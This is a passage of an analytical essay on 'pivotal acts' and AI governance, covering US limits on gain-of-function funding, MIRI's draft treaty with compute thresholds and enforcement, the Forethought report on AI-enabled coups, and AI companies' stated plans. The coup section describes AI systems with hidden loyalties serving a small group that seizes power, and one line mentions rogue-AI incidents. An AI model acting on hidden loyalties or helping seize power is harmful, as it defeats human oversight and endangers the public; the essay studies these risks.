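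The American government has since gone some way towards banning the virus research. An executive order in May 2025 called for a new policy within 120 days, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the policy's release date as 28 July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order.

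The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review projects that might qualify, and researchers who fail to report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to adopt similar safeguards, so it doesn't stop a private laboratory that uses its own money. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. Purely computational work is also mostly exempt.

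Wentworth's example is no longer quite true of the United States, but it still supports much of his pessimism. Six years after a pandemic that killed millions of people, one government has stopped paying for the research. Withdrawing government funding would achieve very little against AI, because private companies pay for most of the leading models. A government would have to forbid the work, persuade other countries to do the same, and check that they had.

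### Legitimacy and the concentration of power

In his first post, Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulatory efforts. A commenter objected that the word conflates several complaints. Someone who calls a new COVID test illegitimate might mean that it doesn't work, that it has side effects, that regulators haven't approved it or that the boss won't allow it. Critch agreed and changed the passage to refer to a broader base of "consensual actors".

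The commenter's distinction is also useful for pivotal acts. An act might be illegal but widely supported, or legal in one country while imposing on others a rule they never accepted. A government could approve an act that is technically reckless. Wide consent is valuable partly because it makes resistance less likely, and partly because it lets more people look for mistakes, which reduces the problem of several laboratories judging alone.

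One commenter suggested a contract in which every developer would promise in advance to stop if the first one to build an AGI asked it to, and the first would promise to treat the others well. Those who signed would have consented to stop, so force would be necessary only against the few who refused to sign. The contract would also make winning less important in the race game by bringing u₂ closer to u₁. But by then the winner might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its promise.

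Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this kind of danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups fail because too few do. An AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The report describes three main risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties that persist when governments and militaries use them, and a small group's exclusive access to capabilities that would help it seize power.

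A developer preparing to stop its rivals by force would create much of this danger even if its intentions were good. It would want exclusive access to its strongest AI, and the AI would have to obey a few people who told it to break the law. The safeguards in the report include training AIs to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. A company that adopted all of these could not easily perform a forcible pivotal act in secret. If it made an exception for emergencies, someone planning a coup could claim there was an emergency.

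Handing the AI to a government doesn't remove the danger. One of Critch's readers predicted that officials would start by telling it to stop unsafe projects, then give it other orders, and that somebody unwise would eventually be in charge. He expected an alliance of companies to do no better. Davidson and his co-authors worried about both heads of state and company executives. Whether a company or a government owns the AI, it helps if several people have to approve each use, if the AI can do only one kind of job, and if somebody outside can switch it off.

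In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI still advised the groups building the most capable AI to aim for the sufficient pivotal act that an AI could most easily be aligned to perform. One reader replied that humanity might need a pivotal act, but that this was a poor reason to recommend one to those groups. The reader argued that a pivotal act requires very good judgement, and that the groups had shown bad judgement by building such AI at all.

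### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI soon stopped relying on a developer to save the world. According to its 2024 strategy update, Soares judged in 2020 that the research effort MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". Also in 2024, MIRI announced that it aimed to convince major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. It did not expect this to be easy, but thought nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

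MIRI's 2017 strategy depended on a minimal aligned AGI that would supply the technology to end the acute risk period. Under its new strategy, MIRI asks governments to stop AGI development without the help of such a system. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make this case to the general public. They propose that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that states be ready to enforce this rule with military force.

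That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the draft's fifteen articles. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. An executive council, initially made up of those two governments, would decide unanimously, and a technical body would conduct inspections and update the limits.

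The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses:

| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10²² operations | Only with monitoring and approval |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training, more than 10²⁴ | Banned |

By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of the computation used to train leading models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000, would have to move the hardware into a monitored facility.

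A rough calculation shows why the authors chose such a small number. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would therefore need

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the banned level. They would need only 18 days to reach the level that requires monitoring, so somebody could still break the lower limit with a small private cluster. And if researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the computing power, the five-year project would take six months. That is why the draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

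The draft allows force only as a last resort. Against a state or group that is credibly trying to build superintelligence, members could use sanctions, restrict trade or appeal to the UN Security Council. If everything else failed, or in an emergency, they could carry out targeted cyber or military operations. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm and stop once the dangerous work stopped. The executive council would then review whether the operation had been necessary and proportionate.

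These provisions answer some of the questions Yudkowsky asked Critch about violence and control, though the answers are uncomfortable. A country that never signed could still be attacked, and because the council must be unanimous, either of its two founding members could presumably block a finding against itself. But unlike a developer's secret plan, the rules would be public, and other governments could argue about them before anyone used force.

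Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement like this would be extremely unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his reasoning that governments worried enough to sign would also see how much power was at stake and fear that someone else would break out first. If chips are kept in monitored buildings, a state can still expel the inspectors and use the chips, but doing so warns the others. Breaking out is less attractive if they can respond before the work is finished. Whether they could respond in time depends on how fast takeoff is, as it does with deterrence by sabotage.

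By mid-2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described a global halt as the only one of the four scenarios it had studied without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It called on the American government to lead the effort and pointed to signs that China was willing to talk. It also quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in April that the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat to humanity's existence. In the autumn, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, after a series of incidents with rogue AI and calls from company leaders and employees for a possible slowdown.

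### Whether the treaty would be a pivotal act

Arbital counts a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime as a borderline case of a pivotal act. The draft agreement has the monitoring but not the unified government, so it would probably be weaker. Each member could leave after twelve months' notice, and the others could use that time to try to make sure it had no means of building superintelligence.

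A halt passes the deck-of-cards test for a pivotal act only if people use the time to make a good outcome much more likely. In its summary, MIRI hopes that they would use it to strengthen international cooperation, protect important infrastructure and work out how to design superhuman minds safely. One critic of the agreement thought it lacked a good plan for how the halt would end and would substantially slow practical safety research on the kind of AI that companies build. The critic was sympathetic to waiting for uploads or enhanced human intelligence, which could supply the missing plan.

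Embryo enhancement needs twenty years to produce adult researchers. If the agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the annual chance of collapse were 1 per cent, its chance of lasting would rise to 82 per cent.

If the halt lasted and people used it well, it would count as a pivotal act on the broad reading, which includes anything that ends the acute risk period, but it is a doubtful case on the narrow reading. MIRI expects the countries to get there in stages, starting with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by regular contact between officials and joint tests of verification, and only then by binding limits. This is very close to what Critch meant by a pivotal process. It also has a specific outcome that readers can examine, a world in which no one can gather enough unmonitored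 chips to train a dangerous AI. However, a country outside the agreement may see little difference between two superpowers enforcing a rule on everyone and one superpower doing so.

Yudkowsky's old prediction that governments would not coordinate competently has not been refuted, because no government has adopted the agreement. But he and his colleagues came to think that aligning an AI for even a limited task was less likely to succeed than persuading states. Christiano had ranked the two in the same order in 2022, although he was much more optimistic about alignment.

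### What developers say they would do with a lead

In 2022, Critch was relieved that the most successful laboratories did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. Their public statements since then don't propose that one company forcibly stop the others. The closest idea is for a group of countries to use a lead in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in October 2024 that democracies form a coalition, secure the strongest AI and a military advantage, and offer the benefits to countries that joined. In January 2025 he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that denying China advanced chips could leave the United States and its allies alone with the most powerful models, at least for a time, and that they might then make their lead last because AI can help build better AI.

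This resembles a pivotal act in that it relies on a lead and aims to durably change who controls AI. But it doesn't by itself end the acute risk period. Companies inside the coalition could still build an uncontrolled superintelligence, and the race game suggests that a rival has more reason to race if it expects the winner to gain lasting control. The coalition's advantage over a company acting alone is that elected governments would make the decisions, though they too could misuse the power.

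Amodei recognised part of this danger in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he listed AI companies themselves among those who might use AI to seize power. He also thought that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was not feasible, because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped. But he thought export controls could give democracies some extra time to be careful.

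By June 2026 Anthropic sounded more open to a pause. MIRI quotes a company blog post supporting "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. The next month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the "tools" to slow down, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). Wanting an option is much weaker than promising to use it, and a company can support a joint pause while refusing to pause alone. Still, as Critch had hoped, both statements imply that the companies would need outside help to slow down.

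OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. If every developer made and kept such a promise, the leader would have no need to use force. But each would have to accept that a rival shared its values, and one insider doubted that the companies were willing to. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.
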